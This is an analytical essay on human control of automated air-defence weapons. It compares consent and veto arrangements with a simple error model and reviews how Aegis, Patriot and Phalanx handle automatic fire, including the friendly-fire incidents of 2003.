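An operator can approve many targets together. Suppose an operator spends 30 seconds comparing forty tracks with the flight plans of friendly aircraft, then approves all forty. That fits easily into 80 seconds, and sixty tracks would take little longer if they came from the same direction and behaved alike. Bohdan Dolintse, a Ukrainian specialist in unmanned aircraft, expects a move in this direction and, in InternetUA's *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі можуть перейти до мережевої системи управління* (2026), describes an operator who oversees the defence of a whole sector, sees how many targets there are and assigns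 interceptors or crews to them.

When an operator approves a group of targets at once, how much control remains depends on what the approval covers. If it covers a fixed list of forty tracks, a person has at least looked at each target's place in the group, and the list would probably qualify as a "specific target group" under the US directive. Approving everything that enters a block of airspace in the next ten minutes is advance authorization, even if the shooting starts only seconds later, because the system may fire at an object that nobody had seen at the time of approval.

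Software can also rank the targets and leave approval to a person. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) proposes a trained program that scores drones by threat, while a human operator accepts or changes the order. If this only cuts each decision from 8 seconds to 2, one operator can approve attacks on all forty drones, but the Cipher Brief essay's objection still applies in full. A better use is to separate the clear cases from the doubtful ones. If 35 of the forty tracks are plainly attack drones, the operator can approve them as a group in 30 seconds and spend 10 seconds on each of the other five. That takes all 80 seconds, leaving no time to fire again at drones that were missed.

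More operators would help against slow drones. If 600 appeared at once, sixty people could consider ten each, though they would need a way to avoid choosing the same targets. Ukraine is short of skilled pilots. SkyFall says it can build 50,000 interceptors a month, but training enough people to fly them is harder. *Interceptor Training and Employment* (2026), a white paper on building interceptor units, argues that AI aids cannot substitute for the fundamentals of the job. It stresses tasks such as managing the airspace and preventing attacks on friendly aircraft. Still, an interceptor that flies itself should need less skill to operate, so automating flight may make it easier to keep people in charge of firing.

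Cheaper interceptors address a different shortage, that of ammunition. According to CSIS, an interceptor drone costs $2,000–4,000 and a Patriot missile about $4 million. An operator with plenty of cheap interceptors does not have to spend time deciding whether a target is worth one, although the number of targets stays the same. A missile shortage can matter more than the time available to decide. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 44% on 15 June 2026 to 17% on 2 July and zero on 6 July. Kyiv Dialogue attributes the fall to dwindling stocks, and automatic fire would have used them up sooner.

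Passive defence, such as concrete shelters, nets and spare transformers, lets the defender ignore some of the attack. If twenty of the forty drones are heading for targets that can survive a hit, two operators can handle the rest. But few targets in a city can survive a hit. In June 2026, 571 drones evaded Ukraine's defences, and Kyiv Dialogue counted 485 objects hit.

Together, these measures let a defender avoid automatic fire against most raids by propeller-driven drones, if the defender is willing to approve targets in groups. They help much less when a gun crew has six seconds to stop a jet-powered drone. More warning could help that crew. The fastest jet-powered Shahed flies at 600 km/h, so a radar that detects it 50 km away gives a command centre five minutes, less the time the equipment needs, to approve the target before it reaches the crew. Without that warning, the crew must either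 fire under a rule that someone set beforehand or let the drone pass.

### Decoys and other aircraft

Automatic fire wastes interceptors when an attack includes decoys. About 40% of the drones that Russia launched in October 2025 were decoys, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, and *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) gives almost the same share for that December. A system that fires at every track would use about two in five of its interceptors on decoys. A defender with cheap interceptor drones might accept that, but one firing Patriots could not do so for long. A human operator may not be able to tell a decoy from a Shahed in 8 seconds either, so decoys are as much a reason for better sensors as for requiring human consent.

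Mistakes are more serious when the aircraft has people in it. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, so its defenders mainly have to avoid their own side's aircraft. The Gulf states have some of the world's busiest airports. During Iran's attacks, allied fighters were also flying there, and Kuwait's defences shot down three American F-15Es by mistake. If an automatic system wrongly classifies one in 10,000 friendly or civil aircraft as hostile, and 1,000 such aircraft pass through its area each day, the chance of at least one mistaken engagement is about 10% on the first day and 63% over ten days. A commander can reduce the risk by closing the airspace or forbidding automatic fire in airliner corridors, but an attacker who learns where the corridors are can send drones along them.

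## Consent and veto during an engagement

If the operator does nothing, a system that requires consent holds fire, while one that allows only a veto fires. An operator who always answers in time gets the same result either way. The choice matters when the operator is busy with another track, can't decide, or is looking at a frozen screen.

Sheridan and Verplank distinguished consent from veto in a ten-level scale of automation they devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell reproduce the scale in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Engineers usually call these "management by consent" and "management by exception".

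### Emergency stops and command by negation

A veto stops one engagement, but an emergency stop shuts down the whole system, so a crew that uses it to save one airliner also stops defending itself against the missiles around it. The Department of Defense directive requires clear procedures for deactivating a system's functions, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If a system can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, the directive also requires it to end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Requiring further input is a form of consent, because the engagement can't continue unless the operator answers.

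Command by negation is a naval practice that sounds like veto but operates between two people. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, describes how the captain delegates defined decisions to a trained warfare officer, who acts at once and keeps the captain informed. The captain steps in only to change or cancel a decision. Navies developed the practice between the Second World War and the 1950s, as radar, aircraft and guided weapons made it impossible for one person to stay available and well enough informed around the clock. It is mainly for defensive and routine actions. In the Australian navy, a warfare officer never decides whether to launch a strike weapon such as a Tomahawk cruise missile.

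Under command by negation, the officer acts unless the captain overrules the decision, so the officer has judged the target even when the captain says nothing. The same ship can combine this practice with consent by requiring the officer's approval before the computer fires. If the computer instead fires unless the officer objects, and the officer is distracted, it may fire without anyone having judged the target.

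### How the two arrangements go wrong

A small model shows what a defender gains and loses by choosing consent or veto. Suppose the computer proposes to fire at a series of tracks. Let p be the chance that a track is hostile, q the chance that the operator answers within the window, and a the chance that the answer is correct. "Friendly" here includes civilian aircraft.

Under consent, the system fires at a hostile track only if the operator answers and is right, which has a probability of qa. It fires at a friendly track only if the operator answers and is wrong. As shares of all tracks, the errors are:

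- hostile tracks let through: p(1 − qa)
- friendly tracks engaged: (1 − p)q(1 − a)

Under veto, a hostile track gets through only if the operator wrongly stops the shot, and a friendly one escapes only if the operator rightly stops it:

- hostile tracks let through: pq(1 − a)
- friendly tracks engaged: (1 − p)(1 − qa)

The table uses p = 0.9 and a = 0.95. These figures are illustrative, and the model ignores interceptors that miss.

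| Chance of an answer (q) | Consent: hostile let through | Consent: friendly engaged | Veto: hostile let through | Veto: friendly engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 0.25% | 2.25% | 5.25% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 0.13% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

If the operator never answers, consent provides no defence and veto becomes fully automatic fire. The 5.25% in the second row means the system is firing at more than half of the friendly tracks, since only 10% of all tracks are friendly. Under veto, a hostile track gets through only when the operator stops the fire by mistake, so fewer get through as the operator answers less often. A commander who counted only the hits on the ship could conclude that an inattentive operator was doing well.

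The third row matches the raid of forty drones in which one operator has time to consider ten. If 36 of the tracks are hostile and four are friendly, about 27 hostile drones get through under consent, and the system almost never fires at a friendly aircraft. Under veto, fewer than one hostile drone gets through on average, but the system fires at about three of the four friendly aircraft.

Switching from consent to veto changes the result only for tracks that get no answer. It stops an extra p(1 − q) hostile tracks and engages an extra (1 − p)(1 − q) friendly ones. With p = 0.9, the first number is nine times the second, so veto does less harm unless hitting a friendly aircraft is more than nine times as bad as letting a hostile weapon through. This threshold depends on p, not on q or a. If only half the tracks were hostile, veto would do less harm only if letting a hostile weapon through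 was the worse error. A ship under missile attack in empty waters might reasonably choose veto, while a battery shooting at cheap drones near a busy airport probably shouldn't.

That comparison assumes that operators are equally attentive under both arrangements. Cowen and Williams doubt this, because they expect people who must approve each action to stay more alert. Suppose operators answer 90% of the time under consent but 50% under veto. Under consent, 13% of tracks are then attacks that get through because they go undetected or no one approves engaging them, and the system engages friendly aircraft in 0.45% of cases. Consent does less harm than veto if hitting a friendly aircraft is more than 2.25 times as bad as letting a hostile weapon through. An alertness effect of that size would change the choice in many cases.

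The experimental evidence for such an effect is thin. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), twelve people each supervised four simulated attack drones. With three versions of the software, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves and got different amounts of help with planning. The fourth version gave up to 30 seconds' notice, then armed and fired unless the participant vetoed the action. Sometimes a text message cancelled a target, and the participant had to make sure the drone did not attack it.

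The veto group did best on several measures, and its drones spent the least time waiting for attention. But it destroyed more of the cancelled targets than two of the other three groups. With three people in each group and eight mistaken strikes in total, this difference was not statistically significant, and the group with the least automation also did worse than those two. The experiment is better evidence about workload, because seven of the eight mistakes came in the sessions with more unexpected events. Earlier experiments by Ruff and colleagues, which Cummings and Mitchell review, found that consent worked better than manual control for people supervising up to four drones, but their results for veto were mixed.

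### What a usable veto requires

A veto gives the operator real influence over an engagement only if the window is longer than the operator's response time. The window has to allow for slow responses as well as average ones, because if half of an operator's responses take more than 8 seconds, an 8-second window makes q only 0.5. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision in the 2003 Iraq war. That is near the bottom of the 9 to 15 seconds per object in the simulated radar task, and the Patriot crews also had too little training and confusing displays that often showed incorrect information.

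With p = 0.9, an operator who agrees with every proposal to fire is right 90% of the time but never prevents a mistake. To do better, the operator also needs information that the computer hasn't used, such as a flight plan, a camera image, a radio call or a track from another ship's radar. A second screen showing the same radar data under the same label adds nothing. The essay in The Cipher Brief acknowledges that even a reviewer who can't redo the computer's analysis may catch obvious errors that people don't make. That is a reason to keep a quick human check, though it won't help when a friendly aircraft looks hostile to both the person and the machine.

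Finally, the stop command has to take effect. A veto is useless if it arrives after a gun has fired, or if a jammed data link delays it until after impact. But if operators can abort an interceptor in flight, they can still veto the engagement after launch. In the earlier example of the destroyer and the supersonic sea-skimmer, if the system launches right after its 12 seconds of overhead, the missile is 19.6 km away and the interceptor meets it about 11 seconds later, 10 km from the ship. An officer who can order the interceptor to self-destruct has most of those 11 seconds to object, and the ship still has time for a second shot. If the officer must approve the launch beforehand, keeping time for a second shot leaves only about 4 seconds to decide. This is a good argument for veto where interceptors can be aborted, although each mistaken launch uses up an interceptor and an abort may come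 too late.

Operators also have to know which arrangement is in force. The Department of Defense directive calls for displays that clearly indicate which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. An operator who wrongly believes the system is waiting for consent may delay answering out of caution, and the system will fire.

### A five-second minimum

Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at ARI, proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The delay would be the default for lethal decisions about people or platforms such as boats when time is not critical. Commanders could waive it for operational reasons, and the armed forces could require longer delays where civilians are present or the target is hard to identify.

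The proposal excludes active protection systems, which shield vehicles from rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles, as well as systems that intercept rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. It also excludes "other inbound intercepts". Viteznik excludes all of these because physics sets the time available and the target is a projectile already in flight.

The choice of five seconds rests mainly on studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers couldn't build even minimal awareness of their surroundings. Their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds, with diminishing returns after that. For an upper limit, Viteznik cites research on combat identification in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made identification significantly worse. This is weaker support, because a soldier working with old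 positions is in a different situation from one who has ten seconds to study current ones.

Viteznik concedes that a five-second delay would be a disadvantage against a Chinese or Russian system that fires at machine speed, and that a longer delay could be a greater one. Viteznik replies that American forces already cope with delays in data and communications, and that fast air-defence systems leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene. The Cipher Brief's objection to reviewers who can't check the machine's work would also apply here. Viteznik partly accepts it, since under the proposal judgement requires training and a good display as well as time.

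Five seconds also looks short compared with the times people took in the experiments on identification and unfamiliar scenarios. It may be enough to notice that something is badly wrong, but probably not to find out what. Five seconds would be more useful under consent, because the system would wait for an operator who needed 12, whereas under veto it would fire while that operator was still thinking.

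The exclusions mean the proposal would change little in missile defence. They are also broader than the physics requires. A grenade leaves no time for a delay, but a lone subsonic sea-skimmer leaves 82 seconds, and a five-second delay would do little to weaken the ship's defence. If the computer decides which rule applies and mistakes a crewed aircraft for an incoming missile, it would treat the engagement as excluded and skip the delay that might have exposed the mistake.

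### Sharkey's levels and the case for veto

Some critics think that neither consent nor veto amounts to adequate control. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, ranks five levels of control, from the most human involvement to the least:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
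3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, considers level 1 ideal and level 2 acceptable if the person has the time and attention to deliberate, but he rejects the other three. He objects to level 3 because people tend to accept a computer's proposal. In an experiment by Cummings with a display for managing Tomahawk missiles in flight, operators at this level were significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong. At level 4, time pressure leaves the operator no chance to doubt the computer's choice, and an attack that goes ahead by default undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians.

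For meaningful control, Sharkey requires a commander or operator to be fully aware of the target area, be able to notice and respond to changes, take an active mental part in the attack, and have a means of stopping it quickly. They must also have time to consider whether the attack is necessary and appropriate and what accidental harm it might do. Few engagements in which a ship has seconds to respond could meet that standard, whether the crew had to consent to an attack or could only veto it.

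The standard fits an attack on a building or vehicle better than the interception of a missile. Before attacking a building, the person can usually wait, and not firing when in doubt protects whoever is inside. When a missile is approaching a ship, not firing endangers the crew. People who prefer veto for defence rely on this difference. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* makes a similar point about delegation between officers, noting that a few extra seconds of deciding can let an incoming missile or aircraft come miles closer. A missile travelling at 850 metres per second covers 6.8 km in the time an officer takes to approve a shot, if approval takes 8 seconds.

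The law still protects civilians over water, however, since airliners and merchant ships cross it too. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) keep a slightly modified version of Sharkey's levels but let the required level vary with the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it performs its tasks. The error model supports that approach. A ship could require consent for tracks in an airliner corridor, where most objects are friendly, and allow veto for low, fast tracks from a hostile coast. The operator would then have fewer tracks to approve, but the safety of an airliner that strayed from the corridor would depend on limits set beforehand and on whether the operator noticed it in time.

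## Automatic modes in Aegis and Patriot

Armed forces have been setting limits of this kind for about forty years. Aegis is the combat system on American destroyers such as the Carney, and Patriot is the US Army's long-range air-defence missile system. Both are area defences, which protect a region or a group of ships or sites, and both can fire on advance authorization. Officers on an Aegis ship write the rules for automatic fire themselves, while Patriot crews have mostly had to choose among rules that engineers wrote years earlier.

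### The rules on an Aegis ship

Just after the Second World War, sailors coordinated a warship's sensors and weapons by hand. *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992) explains that this became impossible once radar began to direct anti-aircraft weapons, because only computers could do the calculations that kept radar and missile working together. The U.S. Navy developed Aegis in response to a growing threat from anti-ship missiles, and the system entered service in 1983. Its radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

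A computer called Command and Decision controls the radar and weapons by applying if-then rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. The "if" part can refer to a track's speed, altitude, bearing and range, its position relative to borders and air routes, and its reply to the coded identification query. The "then" part sets how much the computer does in response to a track that meets those conditions.

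Scharre's *Army of None* gives the best public account of how crews use these rules. Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's original policy on autonomous weapons, and later visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia. The centre's commander, Captain Pete Galluch, explained that a board of a ship's officers and senior sailors starts drafting doctrine months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region and the expected missions. The ship's captain approves the result. The crew groups the doctrine statements into packages, some for ordinary conditions and some for saturation attacks, and checks how they overlap. During the deployment, the ship's captain can activate a prepared package in seconds.

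The Navy does not publish its rules, so the following one is invented. A destroyer is off a hostile coast that lies to the east, and its captain has approved automatic fire at any track that meets all of these conditions:

- its bearing from the ship is between 45 and 135 degrees
- it is less than 25 km away
- it is below 60 metres
- it is faster than 200 metres per second
- its course will take it within 2 km of the ship
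- it has not answered as a friendly or civilian aircraft, and no operator has labelled it friendly.

| Track | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile from the east at 290 m/s, heading for the ship | Yes |
| Airliner climbing out of a coastal airport at 130 m/s and 1,800 m, answering the query | No: too high, too slow and identified |
| Attack drone from the east at 50 m/s | No: too slow |
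| Sea-skimming missile that has flown round to approach from the west | No: wrong bearing |
| Sea-skimming missile that will pass 6 km away, heading for another ship | No: wrong course |
| Friendly jet returning from the east at 240 m/s and 50 m, with a broken transponder, on a course over the ship | Yes |

The crew has to write more rules to cover the drone and the missile from the west, or deal with them in some other way. Lowering the minimum speed to 40 metres per second would cover the drone, but it would also cover a low-flying helicopter that failed to answer the query. The jet in the last row is safe only if an operator knows it is coming and labels it friendly in time, or if the captain has kept friendly aircraft out of that sector.

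The captain can use the range condition to give an officer time to decide before the automatic rule takes effect. Suppose detection and tracking take 8 of the 12 seconds of overhead assumed earlier, and launch takes 4. With the limit at 25 km, the system fires at an 850-metres-per-second missile as soon as it has a track, and at a 290-metres-per-second missile about 9 seconds after it has a track. If the captain lowers the limit to 10 km, the officer has about 15 seconds to consider the faster missile and 60 seconds for the slower one. The ship cannot fire without the officer's consent until the missile reaches 10 km, after which it fires automatically unless the officer vetoes the launch.

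With the lower limit, the interceptor would meet the faster missile only about 3.4 km from the ship, too late for a second shot if the first one missed. The ship would still have time to fire again at the slower missile.

### From manual to Auto-Special

Aegis has four settings for firing at a track. In manual, sailors carry out the engagement with the computer's help. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution, the calculation of when and where to send the interceptor. Auto SM automates more of the process, but a person must still act before anything fires. In Auto-Special, the system fires at any track that meets preset conditions unless someone stops it. Under the definitions in the Department of Defense directive, Aegis is an autonomous weapon system only in Auto-Special, where it is classed as operator-supervised.

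A ship can use different settings for different threats at the same time. One statement might apply Auto SM to aircraft, so a person must approve each shot, while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles.

Scharre watched Galluch's sailors run a mock engagement in each setting. The manual engagement took well under a minute from start to launch, and Semi-Auto took less than half as long. In Auto-Special, the missiles left within "a handful of heartbeats". In the earlier example, the ship had 94 seconds from detection to the last useful launch against the subsonic missile, and 30 seconds against the supersonic one. A practised crew could stop a single subsonic missile in manual, but might need Semi-Auto for a supersonic one. These times come from a calm demonstration in which everyone knew a target was coming.

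Galluch told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two missiles. It becomes harder when the ten or twelve people on watch are also directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting patrol boats while cruise missiles arrive from several directions. "You can miss things coming in," Galluch said. His account supports using Auto-Special in a saturation attack, but he was comfortable spending months in the Gulf with no doctrine active.

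Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless the captain delegates this authority in written orders to the tactical action officer on watch. Galluch had eighteen years of experience and had served on three Aegis ships before taking command of one.

### Stopping an Aegis engagement

The crew follows an engagement on consoles and a large shared screen that shows the interceptor closing on its target. The tactical action officer has a key for the Fire Inhibit Switch. Turning the key to green allows the weapons to fire, while turning it to red or removing it keeps current from reaching them, whatever command the computer sends.

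In the Auto-Special demonstration, the key stayed at red until a target appeared and Galluch ordered it turned to green. The officer turned it back to red as soon as the missile launched. Used this way, the key adds a form of consent to an automatic mode, because the system cannot fire until a person has looked at the situation and turned the key. But turning it to green allows every shot that the active rules permit, so the officer is approving more than one engagement. Turning it back to red disables all the ship's weapons, so it works as an emergency stop.

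The crew can stop a single engagement after launch by ordering the interceptor to destroy itself. Galluch's team did this in the simulator, and the missile vanished from the screen a few seconds later. According to the essay in The Cove that proposed the term "human-starts-the-loop", crews know they may be too slow to interrupt Auto-Special, so they work hard on the rules beforehand.

The key also lets a crew test its rules. On arriving in a new region, the ship activates its doctrine with the key at red, and the crew watches whether ordinary traffic would trigger a launch. This should expose a rule that covers a local helicopter route, but as Scharre points out, it only shows how the rules work in peacetime. According to an article on the naval affairs website CIMSEC, temperature, humidity, wind and sea conditions change the range at which the radar begins to track a target. An officer who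 had 15 seconds under a rule one day might have fewer on another.

### How Patriot sorts its tracks

A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station in a truck and up to eight launchers. Several batteries report to a battalion centre, where an officer, called the tactical director, and an assistant sit at two consoles. According to the U.S. Army field manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*, the system identifies each target as unknown, friendly or hostile, and the crew may engage a hostile one. The control station's computer then sends the launch command and guides the missile towards the target.

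The computer also classifies each track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself. It relies largely on how the object flies. A ballistic missile's high arc hardly resembles level flight, but an anti-radiation missile descends towards the radar, as does an aircraft landing nearby. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that the computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile. Operational tests had already shown that the computer could make this mistake, but nobody had fixed the problem or covered it in the operators' training.

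The classification matters because crews can choose a different firing mode for each type of threat. Semi-automatic mode, which Scharre calls manual, requires an operator's consent to fire, while automatic mode fires unless the operator vetoes it. The operator can abort the missile in flight in both modes. If the battery is in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and semi-automatic for everything else, misclassifying another target as a ballistic missile can also remove the need for consent.

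An early U.S. Army manual describes a choice between automatic and manual identification, separate from the choice of engagement mode. If identification is automatic and engagement is semi-automatic, the operator approves a shot at something the computer has already labelled hostile. If identification is manual and engagement is automatic, the operator decides whether the object is hostile, and that may be the last human judgement before launch.

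### Why the automatic mode was for ballistic missiles

The contractor's engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that one of those engineers told him this. Safeguard was meant to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. After a person gave permission to start, the computer took over most of the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for Safeguard, given its mission and where it would have operated.

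Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft. The Army introduced it in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. From 1988, upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley argues that semi-automatic mode did not give them enough help, because the engagements were too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step.

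The decision budget gives a rough idea of when that is true. Suppose a ballistic missile approaches at 1,700 metres per second and the radar detects it 100 km away. The interceptor flies at 1,500 metres per second and must meet the missile at least 20 km out, and the equipment again takes 12 seconds. The crew then has about 22 seconds to decide. That is enough to approve one shot under a familiar rule, but if four missiles arrive together, the crew has 5 to 6 seconds for each.

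The commander's aims also affect how much time there is to decide. In 2003 the coalition wanted to intercept missiles at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. If the interceptor in the example has to meet the missile 30 km out instead of 20, the time to decide about a single missile falls from 22 seconds to 9.

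Ballistic missiles are also easier than anti-radiation missiles to tell apart from aircraft, so automatic fire at them should be less dangerous to pilots, provided the track is real. In April 2003, interference between radars probably produced a false ballistic missile track, and the interceptors that Patriot launched at it found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

Hawley's main criticism is that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence how the computer chose and engaged targets. An Aegis captain who distrusts automatic fire in one sector can change the rule for that sector, whereas a Patriot crew in 2003 could change modes for a whole type of threat but could not rewrite the rules.

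The Defense Science Board also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to the 2003 war. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With about 60 batteries deployed, Patriot could have observed friendly aircraft 2.5 million times. Even if the system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in a million observations, it would have made two or three such mistakes.

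### What changed in Patriot after 2003

The Army made its first changes during the war, because commanders wanted a second check before a launch. After the loss of the Tornado, it ordered crews to use semi-automatic mode for anti-radiation missiles. Batteries also kept their launchers on standby, so the system could track targets but not fire until someone readied the launchers.

The standby order worked like the key on an Aegis ship, but it relied on everyone knowing which mode was active. When the false track appeared in April, the Patriot battalion's tactical director ordered launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Galluch's team used the same sequence on purpose, but Hawley explains that the Patriot director either did not know the mode or had forgotten it.

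The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from an Air Force controller outside the battery. This protected aircraft, but Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval. In the 22-second example, a 15-second exchange with the controller would leave 7 seconds for everything else. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the arrangement was never tested against one.

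Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* describes rules of engagement that let soldiers respond rapidly to ballistic missiles but that differ for aircraft and cruise missiles because these are slower. Both accounts could be true if the Air Force authorizes fire at ballistic missiles in advance, but neither describes such an arrangement.

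After the war, the Defense Science Board called for more operator control, which it expected to require new software, displays and training. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the identification system, which had performed very poorly. The Army added oversight to its procedure for approving engagements. It also began using incidents like those of 2003 to teach operators that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. But it did not make training much longer, and Hawley thought crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

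Less public information is available about the software. In 2005 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wrote that evaluating a whole battalion required simulators that could present realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. DOT&E also reported that the Army tested a later software version, PDB-7, in 2012 and 2013. Hawley found that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. The displays changed slowly. Defense News' *Raytheon's new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less 'Pong'* (2018) reported that the manufacturer was working on the first new look for the controls in decades, thirteen years after the Defense Science Board had asked for changes.

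The Army has also decided to connect Patriot and its other missile defences to a common command system. This addresses another of the board's complaints, that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Tracks from other radars would give a crew the independent information it needs to use its veto.

### Where people make the decisions

| Stage | Aegis | Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
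| Design | Engineers build the computer, the firing key and the means of aborting a missile | Engineers do the same kind of work and also fix the rules for classifying and engaging tracks |
| Rule-writing | The ship's officers and senior sailors draft the doctrine and the captain approves it | The crew can only choose a mode for each type of threat |
| Activation | The captain, or the tactical action officer under written orders | Operators set the mode, and officers order launchers to be made ready |
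| Supervision | The watch team can turn the key, label a track friendly or abort a missile | The crew can stop an engagement before launch or abort a missile |

In the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot, people have much the same role, which is to stop an engagement if they notice a mistake in time. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, regards this as a real safeguard. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), he stresses that both systems can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. Hawley is more doubtful, arguing that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

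The larger difference arises before the engagement. Scharre argues that Aegis automation carries out the captain's intentions, while Patriot's carried out those of its designers and testers, which the operators might not fully understand. This slightly overstates the contrast, because an Aegis captain also depends on engineers for the software that estimates a track's height and speed. But a captain who has approved and tested a rule is more likely to know when it will fail.

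People also disagree about which of these stages mattered most in Patriot's errors. Scharre and Hawley put much of the blame on training and on an Army culture of trusting the system. Ding (2024), in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that better Army culture could not have prevented the malfunction, and traces it to a disconnect between soldiers and software contractors during development. These explanations overlap, because the designers left in a known classification error and the Army then sent out crews who had not learned about it. If Ding is right, though, training operators to be more sceptical would not be enough, and soldiers would also need a say in the software long before a war.

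Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, give more weight to the moment of firing. They argue that air-defence automation has left operators with roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex", and that decisions made in development cannot replace control at that moment. They say operators need to understand how the system selects targets, know what is happening around them, and be able to question the system's choices. An Aegis crew that wrote its own rules has a good chance of understanding how the system selects targets. The crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado lacked both that understanding and knowledge of the situation around them, since they had unfamiliar equipment and only a radio link to other units. Operators also need time to question a choice, and automatic mode is the least likely to allow it.

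### Use since 2023

Public accounts give little information about which modes crews have used in recent fighting. For the Red Sea, the nine to 20 seconds that Carney's commander gave, and the emphasis on trusting the tactical action officers, suggest that people often decided when to fire, but do not rule out Auto-Special for some missiles. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an official account of Aegis, describes operators selecting the weapon while the computer calculates the firing solution. It also quotes the Aegis programme director at a Navy laboratory as saying that the system "automates critical tasks" when speed is essential. This covers Aegis's general capabilities and does not show what any particular ship did off Yemen.

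In a February 2024 comment under RallyPoint's *When Houthis fire missiles, these Navy warship officers must make split-second decisions* (2024), a former intelligence officer of a Patriot battalion wrote that Patriot took operators out of the loop for missile threats but not for aircraft, and understood Aegis to be fully automated against missiles too. The claim about Patriot fits the history of its automatic mode, but the claim about Aegis is second-hand and conflicts with Galluch's account, in which the captain chooses the setting.

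Reporting on Patriot in Ukraine and the Gulf has concentrated on how many missiles got through and how many interceptors were left, and seldom mentions which mode the system was in. For example, a CIMSEC article about American missile defence against Iran attributes part of the interceptor shortage to "shot doctrine", the rule for how many interceptors to fire at each target. People can also set this rule in advance. A crew with sixteen interceptors and a rule to fire two at each missile can engage eight missiles, whether or not a person approves each launch.

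## Automatic defences against incoming rounds

An Aegis ship's last weapon against a missile that gets past its interceptors is often a gun with an effective range of about 1.5 km. Such guns are point defences, which protect one ship, vehicle or site against a weapon already close to it. Tanks carry smaller systems that stop rocket-propelled grenades, and armies use related ones to protect bases and towns from rockets and mortar bombs. Most of these systems can fire without anyone approving the shot, yet people object to them much less than to other autonomous weapons.

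### Guns that defend ships

The American Phalanx is the most common of these guns. It has six rotating barrels and fires up to 75 rounds a second. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, a page on a naval reference website, reports that about 900 had been built for 22 navies by 2007. The radars, computer and gun share one mounting, so Phalanx can work without the ship's main combat system.

Its rules for choosing targets are much simpler than an Aegis captain's doctrine. The search radar detects an object about 18.5 km away, and the software then applies three tests, according to another NavWeaps article:

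- the object is coming closer
- given its heading and speed, it could turn and hit the ship
- its speed is between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust.

Phalanx does not read the coded replies that identify friendly aircraft, so a friendly jet that passes all three tests becomes a target. A second radar locks on at about 9 km, and the gun opens fire at about 3.6 km. This radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer moves the gun to close the gap between them, correcting the aim far faster than a gunner could. The gun stops when the target disappears from the radar, or when its speed and direction change so abruptly that it must be breaking up. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts 21 seconds at the highest rate of fire.

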